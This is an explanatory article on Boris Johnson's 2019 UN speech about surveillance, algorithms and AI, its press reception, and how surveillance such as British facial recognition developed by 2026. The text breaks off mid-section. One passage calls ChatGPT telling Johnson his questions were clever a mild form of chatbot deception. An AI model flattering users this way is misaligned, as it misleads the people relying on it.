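# Boris Johnson's 2019 UN speech on AI, surveillance and "pink-eyed terminators"

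## What Johnson told the General Assembly

On 24 September 2019, two months after becoming prime minister of the United Kingdom, Boris Johnson gave his first speech as prime minister to the United Nations General Assembly. He spoke in the general debate, the yearly session in which each country's leader or representative addresses the Assembly. Johnson said that British prime ministers customarily use this speech to pledge support for "the rules of a peaceful world". He covered the Gulf and the Middle East in a few lines and devoted nearly all the rest to technology. He warned about sensors in homes and streets, who controls the data they collect, software that decides people's mortgages and medicines, and censorship. He then asked for common global principles to guide new technology and invited the Assembly to a summit in London.

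Most of the warnings in Johnson's speech concern connected devices and data. He talks about algorithms for about a minute, and the term AI occurs only once, in a passage that also covers synthetic biology and nanotechnology, according to the official text the British government published the next day as *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2019). People remember the speech mainly for its "pink-eyed terminators" and "terrifying limbless chickens", and often take it for a speech about artificial intelligence. UN News' *UK's Johnson warns of dystopian digital future* (2019) described its main subject as AI "run amok", which overstates AI's place in the speech.

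### The night of the speech

Hours before Johnson spoke in New York, the UK Supreme Court ruled against him in *R (on the application of Miller) v The Prime Minister* (2019). Some weeks earlier, he had advised the Queen to prorogue (suspend) Parliament for five weeks, shortly before 31 October, when the UK was then due to leave the European Union. All 11 justices held that this advice was "unlawful, void and of no effect". They found that the suspension stopped Parliament from doing its job at a critical time, and that the government had given the court no justification for it.

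He did not mention the ruling at the UN. The speech ended after 10 p.m., more than 12 hours into the day's speeches, and according to the Associated Press he was flying home within the hour. The United Nations verbatim record lists him second to last, between Shinzo Abe of Japan and the head of Morocco's government. Johnson greeted the remaining delegates as his "faithful late night audience". AFP reported in Dawn's *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019) that the hall was largely deserted by then and that those still there gave him some laughs and some baffled looks.

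AFP reported that the speech lasted 20 minutes. The United Nations' official video, *United Kingdom* (2019), runs 16 minutes and 37 seconds, including the formalities at either end. Johnson speaks for just under 16 minutes, according to Rev's timed transcript, *Boris Johnson Speech Transcript* (2019).

The official text, the UN record and Rev's transcript differ in small ways, mostly because Johnson ad-libbed. In the UN record he refers to the speech's "slightly gloomy proem", or preface, a phrase missing from the government's version. He said this about five minutes in, so by his own account the warnings about surveillance, algorithms and censorship were only the introduction. He mentioned the terminators and chickens shortly afterwards. Neither the official text nor the AP and AFP reports credit a speechwriter.

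### The argument, in order

Johnson began by questioning whether people still control their tools. He said the human race "had the advantage" over print, the steam engine, aviation and atomic power, but that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age". A reader in the 2020s may hear in this a fear of what AI researchers call loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Johnson spent the following minutes on the more ordinary concern that information about people is held by others.

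Johnson began by saying that it already "takes real effort to conceal your thoughts" from Google. He then described cities full of sensors, joined by the internet of things (everyday objects connected to the internet), where drivers would always find a parking space and no bin would go unemptied. The same technology, he said, could also keep every citizen under surveillance around the clock, though he did not mention cameras. In the home, a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, would pretend to take orders while watching its owner. Mattresses, fridges, front doors and electricity meters would each record people's habits and send the records to a "great cloud of data" that nobody in the house could find or control.

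Johnson then called data "the crude oil of the modern economy". He said people were becoming a resource themselves as they tapped at their phones, much as decaying leaves once turned into hydrocarbons. He used the old comparison between data and oil to complain that nobody knows who should own the oil fields, who has a right to the proceeds, or who decides what happens to the data.

Johnson then turned to automated decisions, which software makes about a person with no meaningful human involvement. He asked whether "the machines - and only the machines" should decide who gets a mortgage or insurance, or which surgery and medicines a patient receives. He was concerned that someone could be refused with no human to hear the "extenuating circumstances", and asked "How do you plead with an algorithm?" His phrase "only the machines" suggests he would not object to a bank clerk or doctor who consults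 a program and then decides. He also worried that someone might have programmed the machines to fool or cheat the people subject to their decisions. Appealing to a human would not necessarily help in that case, since the human might not know about it either.

Johnson's last warning was that the platforms that carry cheap instant messages could also censor every conversation as it happens, deleting the offending words. He said this was already happening in some countries, which he did not name. He called such practices "digital authoritarianism" (a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control its people) and described them as "an emerging reality".

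Johnson then said he was giving the speech because the UK was a leader in technology and governments had been slow to see the unintended consequences of the internet. He compared the internet to nuclear power in its capacity for good and harm. He went on to describe a good and a bad possible outcome for each of three emerging technologies. AI might bring robots that wash and care for the old, or terminators that "cull the human race". Synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, might regrow livers or produce limbless chickens. Nanotechnology might beat disease or leave tiny robots multiplying in human cells.

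Johnson then argued against fear of science and technology. He said that inventors were punished in Greek myths, as when Zeus chained Prometheus to a rock for bringing fire to mankind and an eagle ate his liver each time it regrew. This went on forever, Johnson said, "a bit like the experience of Brexit" if some members of Parliament had their way. He did not otherwise mention Brexit. He said that people in 1829 had thought the human body could not withstand the speed of Stephenson's Rocket, an early steam locomotive, and that opponents of vaccination in 2019 were putting their own children in danger. "I totally reject this anti-scientific pessimism," he said. He then listed things that were going well, including cochlear implants, a phone app that helps blind people find their way, mobile payments in Africa for people without bank accounts, cheaper renewable energy and treatments fitted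 to a patient's genes.

After describing the benefits of new technologies, Johnson made his main point, that their design, and "what values inform their design", will shape the future of humanity. He did not call for technology to be slowed down. He said the outcome could range from an "Orwellian world" of censorship and control to a world of "emancipation, debate and learning". He used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the standard for judging new technology. The Assembly had adopted it seven decades earlier with no votes against, and it protects free expression, privacy at home and in correspondence, and the right to seek and pass on information. Johnson feared the declaration would "mean nothing" unless new technology reflected its spirit.

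### What he asked for

Johnson said that academic committees, company boardrooms and industry standards groups were "writing the rulebooks of the future" month by month, and making ethical judgements in the process. He therefore proposed that designers make those judgements "transparent to all", and that countries sharing Britain's values make themselves heard "more loudly" in standards bodies, which write the technical specifications that products and networks follow. "Above all", he said, governments should agree "a common set of global principles to shape the norms and standards" for emerging technology.

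Johnson wanted the "right balance" between leaving people and companies free to invent and having governments supervise them, but he did not say where that balance lay. He praised the work of the EU, the Commonwealth and the UN and said that everyone had to be "more ambitious". He did not propose a treaty, a regulator or a ban, and he offered no draft of the principles.

The concrete part of the speech was Johnson's invitation to the Assembly to attend "a summit in London" the following year, which would "assemble the broadest possible coalition" for the task. Computer Weekly's *PM invites global leaders to discuss ethics in tech* reported the summit as a firm announcement. It was to cover emerging technology as a whole, and neither the invitation nor the proposals before it singled out AI.

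### The case at its strongest

Johnson only outlined his argument, and the jokes do not help it, but it is a serious argument once the details are filled in. A city that wants to know which parking spaces are free needs sensors, a network and a database. Engineers decide early on whether the sensors record who is there or only that something is, how long the records last, and who may search them. Those choices determine whether the city can use the same equipment to follow a particular person. Similarly, a lender's software may or may not let staff overrule it. Once a thousand cities or banks have bought such a system, changing any of this is slow and expensive. A parliament that waits for harm before acting will therefore be regulating decisions that other people made years earlier, in committees that no elected government attended. If democracies want technology that leaves people free,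 they have to take part in those decisions while the design can still be changed easily.

The strength of Johnson's argument depends on whether a technology's design determines how it is used, and his examples give this mixed support. Software that deletes words from a private conversation has to be built for that purpose. But a sensor built in good faith to report full bins may also serve a later government's other purposes well, and then laws on what the police and officials may do with the data matter more than the bin's design. Johnson asked for "the right safeguards" alongside good design but did not say what they were.

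Johnson's wish for technology to reflect "our values" is also in some tension with his wish for global principles. The governments he accused of digital authoritarianism are presumably members of the Assembly too. If they sign, the principles may have to be vague enough for them to accept, and if they stay away, the principles will not be shared by all countries. He cited the Universal Declaration as evidence that agreement is possible, although he described it as the first "and perhaps only" time that humanity had united behind one set of principles.

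### Five kinds of statement

Johnson mixed several kinds of claim in his speech, and each kind needs a different test of whether he was right.

| Kind of statement | Example from the speech | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about 2019 | Some countries already censor messages in real time | Look at the evidence from 2019 |
| Flat prediction | "your mattress will monitor your nightmares" | See whether it happened |
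| Conditional warning | Smart-city technology "could also be used" for constant surveillance | See whether it can do this, and whether anyone has used it so |
| Either-or question | Care robots or terminators? | No test: Johnson committed himself to neither answer |
| Proposal | Common global principles; a London summit | See whether governments did it |

In one of his either-or questions, Johnson asked whether AI would mean robots "washing and caring for an ageing population" or "pink-eyed terminators". A report that he predicted killer robots would quote only half of the question. He also deserves no credit for foreseeing the dangers of AI, since he did not say which answer he expected, or that either was likely.

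The flat predictions are harder to judge than they look, because Johnson put no dates on them and it is not obvious how literally he meant a fridge that beeps for more cheese. The questions about mortgages and medicine do not fit the scheme neatly either. Although he phrased them as questions, he offered no cheerful alternative and was plainly worried about how people could use software, so it seems fairest to treat them as conditional warnings.

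In July 2023, a clip of the speech's smart-cities passage circulated on Facebook with a caption calling it the "Smart City Agenda", as if Johnson were announcing a plan to watch everyone. *Old speech of Boris Johnson taken out of context* (Vivek J, 2023), a fact-check for the website Logically Facts, rated this false because the full speech shows him warning against misuse.

The sources disagree on one word in that passage. The official text and the UN record have "could also be used", but Rev and the quotation from the clip in Vivek J. have "can". Rev's transcript is not very reliable (it has "our souls" where the official text has "our cells"), but two separate hearings of "can" make it quite likely that he said it. "Can" is a slightly stronger claim because it implies that the technology was already capable of this, though it is still much weaker than "will". The spoken version is also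 stronger towards the end of the speech, where the official text has "we can vanquish killer diseases" and the UN record has "will" instead of "can".

### The limbless chickens

Johnson's reference to chickens has a precedent in *Fifty Years Hence* (1931), Winston Churchill's essay on the coming half-century, which the website Teaching American History reproduces. Churchill expected people to "escape the absurdity of growing a whole chicken" for the breast or wing by growing those parts separately. He considered this progress and said the new foods would be practically indistinguishable from the old. He was much gloomier elsewhere in the essay. He thought it better to halt material progress than to be "mastered by our own apparatus", which is close to Johnson's opening point about control, and he feared that science would let tyrannies dictate even their subjects' wishes.

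Gizmodo's *Was Boris Johnson Trying to Quote Churchill During His Dystopian Chicken Speech* suggested that Johnson had the essay in mind, but acknowledged, "We don't know for sure". The guess is reasonable, as Johnson had published a book about Churchill in 2014. However, the two images do not quite match, since Churchill imagined a wing without a chicken, while Johnson imagined a chicken without wings and meant it to frighten people. Fears about mastery by machines are also common, so two politicians could easily arrive at them separately.

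Churchill's version is the one people now eat. Ataman reported in November 2026 that restaurants and campuses in California were serving a blend of plant ingredients and chicken grown from cells in tanks, at prices the company compares to premium organic chicken (*Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*). Florida and Texas ban such meat, and a federal appeals court has upheld Florida's ban, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026).

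## How journalists, campaigners and scholars read the speech

The general press mentioned the chickens in far more headlines than the summit. Commentators disagreed about whether Johnson was serious, and some who believed he was did not think he was the right man to give the warning.

### Spectacle and evasion

The Associated Press called the speech "a caffeinated screed". Its report opened with Johnson's oddest lines, then listed the subjects he had not addressed "with any substance": Brexit, that day's court ruling, and the political fight that some people thought threatened his premiership.

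Others were ruder. Gizmodo Australia likened Johnson's delivery to a third grader's book report and said he often changed the subject when things went badly. It asked whether he wanted to distract people from his troubles at home or was "sincerely worried about time travelling deathbots". Tangermann's *5 Insane Quotes From Boris Johnson's Bizarre UN Speech About Tech* suggested that he had watched too much *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong, or fired his speechwriter.

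The distraction theory has some problems. CNN reported that Johnson had already answered reporters' questions about the ruling before he spoke, saying he respected the judiciary but disagreed "profoundly" with the judgment. A speech to a largely empty hall at three in the morning British time is also a poor way to change the subject. If he meant to distract the British media, he failed, since Keeling (2019), in *The British media failed to address the other disgraceful moment Boris Johnson*, complained the next day on the left-wing website The Canary that they were fixated on the court story. In any case, Johnson owed an explanation to Parliament, which was about to sit again, more than to the General Assembly. His motive for choosing the subject also doesn't affect whether his warnings were sound.

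CNN also found the speech "at times rambling" and said that, unlike several other leaders, Johnson did not talk about climate change or promise to cut emissions. He did refer once to "our common struggle against climate change", in the passage on renewable energy, but he made no pledges.

Tangermann's more substantial criticism was that some of the warnings were wrong. He doubted that mattresses would monitor nightmares, and said computers were "not even close" to taking important decisions out of human hands.

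### A serious warning in odd language

The business and technology site Verdict disagreed with Tangermann about this. It called the terminators a "lazy cliche" that AI researchers despise and tabloids love, but thought Johnson was right that governments have to make sure technology benefits everyone.

Verdict also supplied some of the evidence that Johnson had left out. It cited Edward Snowden's leaked documents on American and British spying as evidence of mass surveillance, and Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, as evidence that personal data is valuable. Its example of computers making decisions about people was China's social credit system, which had blocked the sale of millions of transport tickets. That example does not quite fit, because Johnson asked about decisions made by "only the machines" and Verdict did not show that software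 had acted alone. Still, lenders had used software to score applicants for decades by 2019, so Tangermann's answer was too confident.

The trade press paid most attention to the summit. ITPro's *Boris Johnson summons world leaders for tech summit* noted that details were thin, and the government had not answered ITPro's request for more by the time of publication. UN News put global standards in its headline but reported that Johnson had called on the UN to set them. He had instead given the UN the job of ensuring that no country missed out on the benefits of technology.

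Keeling collected four British newspaper headlines, from the Mirror, the Independent, the Guardian and the Mail. The table below also includes one from Business Insider, which Tangermann linked to, and headlines from four other outlets whose reports appear above or in the account of the speech.

| What the headline mentions | Outlets |
|---|---|
| Limbless chickens | Independent, Guardian, Mail, Business Insider, Dawn |
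| Terminators or killer robots | Guardian, Mail, Business Insider, Dawn |
| Brexit and the eagle | Mirror, Independent, Mail |
| World leaders meeting to discuss technology | Computer Weekly, ITPro |
| Global standards | UN News |
| Openness about designers' ethical judgements | None |
| A louder voice in standards bodies | None |

Keeling's four headlines are not a fair sample, since she chose them to show that the press had missed the point. The articles also covered more than headlines can. AFP's report in Dawn mentioned the principles and the summit, though well below the chickens, and the Associated Press quoted the line about standards bodies but left out the summit. Still, none of these headlines mentioned the two proposals that Britain could have started on without waiting for the rest of the world to agree. Johnson is partly to blame, because he could have guessed that newspapers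 would choose the limbless chicken over the point about standards bodies he put next to it.

### Hypocrisy

Keeling thought Johnson was "right on the money" about the danger. She complained that his party's government was using technology in the authoritarian way he described, and that reporters were too focused on the jokes to notice.

Her main evidence was the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which became law while Johnson was foreign secretary. She quoted Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, who called it the "most extreme surveillance law ever passed in a democracy". The Act lets ministers order internet providers to keep a record, for up to 12 months, of the websites and apps each customer connects to, but not the particular pages. Officials in many public bodies can obtain those records. The Act also gives the intelligence agencies explicit powers to hack devices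 and to collect data in bulk, which resembles Johnson's "great cloud of data" and inevitably includes data about many people whom nobody suspects of anything.

Ministers defended the Act by pointing to its safeguards, above all what they called the "double lock". Before the agencies can intercept messages, hack a device or collect data in bulk, a minister and then a serving or retired senior judge must approve the warrant. In urgent cases the judge may review some kinds of warrant afterwards. An order to an internet provider to keep records also needs a judge's approval, and an independent commissioner inspects the agencies and reports every year.

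These constraints are real and are a fair answer to anyone who groups Britain with a state that deletes words from private messages. They are a weaker answer to Johnson's own argument, because he told the UN that technology should be "designed from the outset for freedom", with safeguards in addition. A system that records which sites everyone visits, and then restricts who may see the records, has safeguards but was not designed for freedom from the outset.

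Johnson's personal responsibility for this is less clear. The government had written the bill before he joined the Cabinet in July 2016. But he then spent two years as foreign secretary, one of the ministers who authorise this kind of surveillance. The foreign secretary signs warrants for GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications.

Keeling also accused the government of wanting technology companies to build in a "key" to encrypted messages, an idea that Snowden called "extraordinarily dangerous". She found Johnson's worry about machines programmed "to fool us" hard to take when his senior adviser was Dominic Cummings. Cummings had run Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the EU. Keeling said the campaign had bombarded voters with misleading adverts and that Cummings had boasted afterwards about its use of data.

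Butler (2019) discussed the speech in *Boris's fake Don Quixote lances scrutiny of dark AI arts*, a column for the South African site BusinessLive. According to the summary under the headline, Johnson was playing the clown at the UN while planning to bypass the democratic process with algorithms.

A row over the government's own use of personal data was already going on in London. Computer Weekly reported the news of the summit alongside allegations that the government could use personal data from Gov.uk, its main website, to target citizens with political messages. Alison Pritchard, who ran the Government Digital Service, said there was "nothing sinister" about the use of the data. She told reporters that the aim was to see whether people, in aggregate, were taking up services they might need because of Brexit. According to ITPro, she insisted that this was lawful and was not targeted advertising.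 She also admitted that it was "a really difficult space to operate in".

Keeling's charge weakens Johnson's claim that Britain was "a global leader in ethical and responsible technology", and so a natural host for the summit, more than it weakens his warnings. It does not make the warnings false, and she did not say that it did. If she was right about his government, they were if anything more urgent, because he was presiding over some of the danger he described so vividly.

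### The trouble with terminators

Lancaster University's *Beyond Heaven and Hell*, an essay that opens with Johnson's question about care robots and terminators, builds on the argument by the researchers Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo that fears about future AI distract people from the risks of systems already in use. The essay adds that making fun of the Terminator can have the same effect. It quotes Mathieu Webster of NHS Shared Business Services, who wanted people to understand that AI is "not something to be frightened of. It's not the Terminator". That reassurance does not address a patient's worry about, for example, who can see her medical records.

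The essay also draws on Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology, who argues that people who reject the idea of superintelligent machines often slide into saying that AI is benign and that humans control it, which does not follow. The essay finds something like this in a 2016 answer by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Suleyman first said that "we are in control" of machine learning systems, and then that a good system is one "that we have control over". The second statement implies that there could be systems that people do not control. The essay concludes that the Terminator is still implicit in such claims, because a good and obedient AI only makes sense in contrast with a bad one.

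This is only partly fair as a criticism of Johnson. He gave the terminators one line and hardly neglected the more ordinary harms, though the headline writers did. Not everyone who dismisses the Terminator goes on to reassure people, either. Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in advice to Johnson for the Daily Mirror, said he "doesn't need to worry about the Terminator", then turned to what terrorists and criminals could do with AI, and to a fake video of the prime minister threatening Iran.

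Many people in AI blame the public's fears on hostile news coverage full of Terminator pictures. In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested one part of this belief, that the coverage is negative, by running AI news from 1956 to 2018 through a Google program that scores how positive or negative a text's wording is. The results did not support that claim. Garvey and Maskal worried that the belief itself did harm, since scientists who think the press is against them may stop talking to journalists and the public. The Lancaster essay's author had written that scary stories "appear" to dominate the media, and later added a note about the study.

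The study used a program that scores wording, so it would not detect a still from the film accompanying a cheerful article about robots. Its data also end the year before Johnson's speech, and coverage may have changed since. *The guarded engagement loop*, a 2026 paper on the adoption of generative AI, cites a large study of headlines around the world in which most were neutral but negative ones outnumbered positive ones. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that technologists complain in private of relentless "killer robots" stories, but finds some research supporting the opposite complaint, that reporters are too easily impressed.

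There is more direct evidence on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. A survey of Americans that Good Authority described found that killer-robot fiction had no significant effect on the general population's views, but a strong effect on those of science fiction fans. Most opponents of the weapons gave moral or tactical reasons and did not mention films.

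Officials may be more susceptible to science fiction than the public. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* argues that the US defence bureaucracy draws on these stories too. The stories need not be frightening. In the second *Terminator* film a machine protects people, and the United States described autonomous weapons in rather similar terms in written submissions to UN talks between 2014 and 2022, as a way to shield humans from harm, carry out human decisions and use force with superhuman accuracy. People can therefore use the same films to argue for or against regulation, and mentioning the Terminator does not necessarily help the case for rules.

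### Was the speech hostile to technology?

Weiss (2022), in *Why do British politicians have so little to say about technology?*, took the speech as a sign of "wider scepticism" in Johnson's government about the benefits of technology. He quoted only the gloomy parts and altered one of them. Johnson asked, "Are we doomed to a cold and heartless future" in which computers say yes or no? Weiss replaced the first words with "this is a" in brackets, which turned the question into a statement.

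The rest of the speech plainly contradicts that reading. Johnson called himself "profoundly optimistic" about technology and listed among its successes a 3D-printed British rocket engine and solar power for African homes without electricity. If anything, he was too enthusiastic. He said that tiny robots able to swim through the body and attack diseased cells were already "revolutionising medicine", though no hospital could yet offer anything close to this.

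Weiss's wider complaint is more convincing. He argued that the government had been most active on regulation and had said little about how it would use technology to improve public services, health or jobs. The speech supports this, since Johnson listed scientists' and companies' achievements but announced no policy to produce more of them.

### "I love ChatGPT"

Johnson's later remarks are also hard to reconcile with Weiss's reading. After leaving office, he called for Britain and the United Arab Emirates to work more closely on AI, according to The National's *Former British PM Johnson calls for stronger ties with UAE in AI* (2024). In February 2025 he held a conversation in Dubai with an AI version of Winston Churchill, described in Aletihad's *Boris Johnson-Winston Churchill conversation pioneers live AI interaction* (2025).

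Johnson's best-known comments date from October 2025, when newspapers in several countries reported that he loved ChatGPT. They came from an interview with the broadcaster Al Arabiya English. In *Boris Johnson*, Prendergast, who interviewed him for the channel, describes an hour-long conversation that was largely about war and British politics. The channel's article on what seems to be the same interview, *Israel must allow Palestinians to 'decide how to run their own lives'* (2025), was about Gaza.

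The Independent's *Boris Johnson gushes over using ChatGPT while writing books* quoted Johnson as saying, "I love AI. I love ChatGPT." He was working on several books and enjoyed being told that his questions were clever. The Daily Beast's *Boris Johnson Admits to Using ChatGPT to Write Books* overstated this in its headline, since he said only that he asked it questions. His enthusiasm is surprising because he had warned the UN about an Alexa that would "pretend to take orders" and machines built to fool their users. A chatbot that calls every question brilliant is a mild example of that kind of deception.

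Johnson had already been optimistic in 2019, but he now talked mainly about saving money. He said that AI could do much of the legal and planning work that had made HS2, a high-speed railway, so expensive. Barber, in *Boris Johnson says Chat GPT should be used to cut the costs*, reported that he also wanted automated systems to make care cheaper for older and disabled people, by reminding an imaginary "Mrs Miggins" to take her pill and offering to find someone to help with her shopping. Barber objected that software can issue reminders but cannot give the care that a person does.

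## Did the surveillance and automated decisions he described arrive?

Much of what Johnson warned about already existed when he spoke. Several of his predictions about the home described products then on sale, and software in China was blocking private messages. Surveillance of public places has grown a great deal since, but mostly falls well short of watching everyone all the time.

| Warning | In September 2019 | By late 2026 | Did it come true? |
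|---|---|---|---|
| Cities use sensors to watch every citizen round the clock | Close to reality in Xinjiang; trials of live facial recognition in Britain | Many more countries have the tools; British police scan millions of faces a year | In part |
| Household devices send people's habits to a distant cloud | Already on sale | Still true, with less choice for some Alexa owners | Yes, but it was not a prediction |
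| Mattresses monitor nightmares | Beds tracked sleep, heart rate and breathing | A watch app responds to signs of nightmares | Nearly |
| Only machines decide, and nobody can plead with them | Automated lending was common, with a legal right to a human review | England's 2020 exam grades came close; the right to a review survives | In part |
| Software censors private conversations as they happen | WeChat did this in China | Still documented mainly abroad | Yes, as he said at the time |

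### Cities full of sensors

San Diego fitted more than 3,000 street lamps with cameras and sensors to save energy and collect data on traffic and parking. In August 2018, the year before Johnson's speech, its police began using the footage to investigate crimes. After protests, the mayor had the cameras switched off in 2020, but the city later approved a new set for the police.

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019), the best-known attempt to count such systems worldwide, was published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in the same month as the speech. Feldstein, one full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news reports, company documents and academic articles. They found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries: smart-city platforms in 56, facial recognition in 64 and "smart policing", such as software that predicts crime, in 52.

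A country needed only one documented system to count, so a government with a single pilot scheme scored the same as China. The index also did not separate lawful from unlawful surveillance. Feldstein acknowledged that governments hide what they do and that sellers such as Huawei have reasons to exaggerate. IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* complained that Feldstein's paper misjudged how much more surveillance China carries out than Western democracies. That complaint matters for Feldstein's finding that 51% of advanced democracies used these tools, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. The percentages count governments that have the equipment, so they do not show that democracies watch their people more.

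The updated count in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) reached 97 of 179 countries. Some of the increase may come from the method, since Feldstein added a category for social media monitoring and had three more years of documents to search. It is somewhat fairer to compare the 78 countries with facial recognition in public places to the earlier 64.

Buying a system does not guarantee that it works. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) describes 8,000 cameras in Lahore that had no obvious effect on crime in the surrounding province, and a Kenyan smart city that had barely started after 13 years. People Feldstein spoke to in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater".

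Estimates of the number of surveillance cameras in China run to hundreds of millions, but they are rough and do not show how many cameras can recognise a face or send pictures to the police. The systems that the authorities connect to the cameras are more informative than the count. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), a study of how chatbots could help with surveillance, describes two of them. Sharp Eyes combines cameras with number-plate readers and maps. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform reportedly links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and continually checks for behaviour that the authorities associate with unrest.

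Police in Xinjiang, home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, were using the second system before Johnson spoke. In May 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of its phone app, which prompted officers to look into people who used too much electricity or avoided their neighbours. This is the closest match to Johnson's warning, which also mentioned electricity meters. But the system picks out people for the police to investigate, and does not require an official to watch everyone. Feldstein still called Xinjiang "an extreme case" in 2022.

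### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police were already testing live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, when Johnson gave the speech, though he did not mention it. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) traces its use in public to a music festival in Leicestershire in 2015, followed by ten trials in London between 2016 and 2019. Twenty days before the speech, the High Court ruled that South Wales Police were using it lawfully. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2020, and forces stopped using the cameras for nearly two years.

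Police use of facial recognition has grown since then. According to Wilding, police scanned 4.7 million faces in 2024 and 8.6 million in 2025. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, puts the 2024 figure for England and Wales at 4.6 million. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) reports 1.7 million scans in London alone in the first four months of 2026, and the first use at a protest that May. In November, 100 London officers were trying out handheld scanners, according to the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2026).

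These figures are for scans, so a commuter who passes a camera every day may be counted dozens of times. Even if every scan in 2025 had been of a different person, only about one in seven people in England and Wales would have been scanned.

The cameras also run for much less time than the figures suggest. London's Metropolitan Police, or Met, usually operate them from a van, but from October 2025 to March 2026 they fixed cameras to street furniture in Croydon, south London. Johnson had imagined "bollards communing invisibly with lamp posts", and SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) mentions lamp posts as one place for such cameras. More than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026)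 implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours in those six months.

The police therefore left most of Croydon's capacity unused. Policy and staffing limited its use, and a police force can change those more easily than it can install a camera. According to Liberty's *Facial Recognition*, the Met plans to have fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 and elsewhere in London in 2027. The west London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham has approved equipment that would allow later facial recognition searches of images from 500 ordinary street cameras. That may be closer to what Johnson feared, because nobody has to be on a watchlist when the camera records them.

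#### Does it work, and is it legal?

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported 962 arrests and only ten false alerts from more than three million scans in a year. The force gives the error rate as 0.0003% of scans, but the share of alerts that were wrong is more useful to someone the cameras have just flagged. POST reports 2,077 alerts, so about one in 200 was wrong. That is still a good result, and the Met arrested none of the ten people wrongly flagged.

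The effect on crime is less clear. The Met reported a 10.5% fall in crime in the Croydon area from the previous year. Wilding examined an earlier Met figure for the ward with the cameras and found that crime had risen near one of the sites and in three of the six neighbouring wards. Wilding's employer belongs to Liberty, a campaign group that supported the 2020 case, but the point that cameras may move some crime elsewhere is fair.

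Shaun Thompson, a community worker, had a worse experience than the ten people in the Met's figures. In February 2024 officers stopped him near London Bridge because the facial recognition system had matched him to a picture of his brother. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy, and their lawyer argued that the policy allowed facial recognition cameras in most of London's public spaces.

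The High Court dismissed the challenge to the Met's facial recognition policy on 21 April 2026, in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The policy allows the cameras at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also requires officers to consider the effect on protest, and the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it does not match. The judges found these rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary use. They refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered, because the case was about the quality of the rules. The judgment is therefore poor evidence either way on whether Londoners can avoid the cameras. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*,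 reported that an appeal was planned.

Parliament has yet to pass a law specifically on facial recognition. The Home Office promised one on 4 November in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), along with a code of practice and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force using the technology. The formal plan, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), would also cover other public bodies. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, welcomed this. But he noted in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that the government had not explained what "necessity and proportionality" would mean, or whether the watchdog would have enough money. On 17 November, more than a decade after the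 first police trial of the technology, the bill was still not before Parliament.

### The home

Johnson described his household examples in the future tense, but most were already on sale. Samsung had sold a fridge with internal cameras since 2016, so its owner could check from the supermarket whether there was cheese at home. Some door locks opened when the owner's phone came near. Octopus Energy, a British supplier, had a tariff that changed price every half hour, though the smart meter only recorded usage and did not go "hustling" for a better deal.

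Johnson's prediction that mattresses would monitor nightmares was slightly bolder. Sleep Number and Eight Sleep already sold beds that tracked heart rate, breathing and movement, but a restless night doesn't necessarily mean the sleeper had a nightmare. Johnson was wrong about the mattress but closer than the critics who laughed at him, because in November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared NightWare, an Apple Watch app for adults with nightmares linked to trauma. The app learns the wearer's usual pulse and movements during sleep and vibrates gently when changes in them suggest a nightmare, ideally without waking the person.

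His more serious claim, that people would have no control over the records, was too strong in 2019, since Amazon let Alexa users listen to and delete their recordings. But in 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings indefinitely and failing to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. Its subsidiary Ring, which makes doorbells and home cameras, agreed to pay $5.8 million over charges including that it let staff and contractors watch customers' private videos.

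On 28 March 2025, Amazon withdrew a setting that let some Echo speakers process requests without sending the recording to the company. It said Alexa's new generative AI features needed the cloud's computing power. The setting had worked on only three models, for customers in the United States using English, so most owners were unaffected. Users can still tell Amazon not to keep their recordings, but those who relied on the setting now have to trust the company to comply.

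### "How do you plead with an algorithm?"

The law already addressed this question when Johnson asked it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which then applied in Britain, a person facing an important decision made solely by software could generally give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Less than a year later, his own government's actions showed that such a right might offer little protection.

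Ministers cancelled England's summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years. For A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, this worked as follows:

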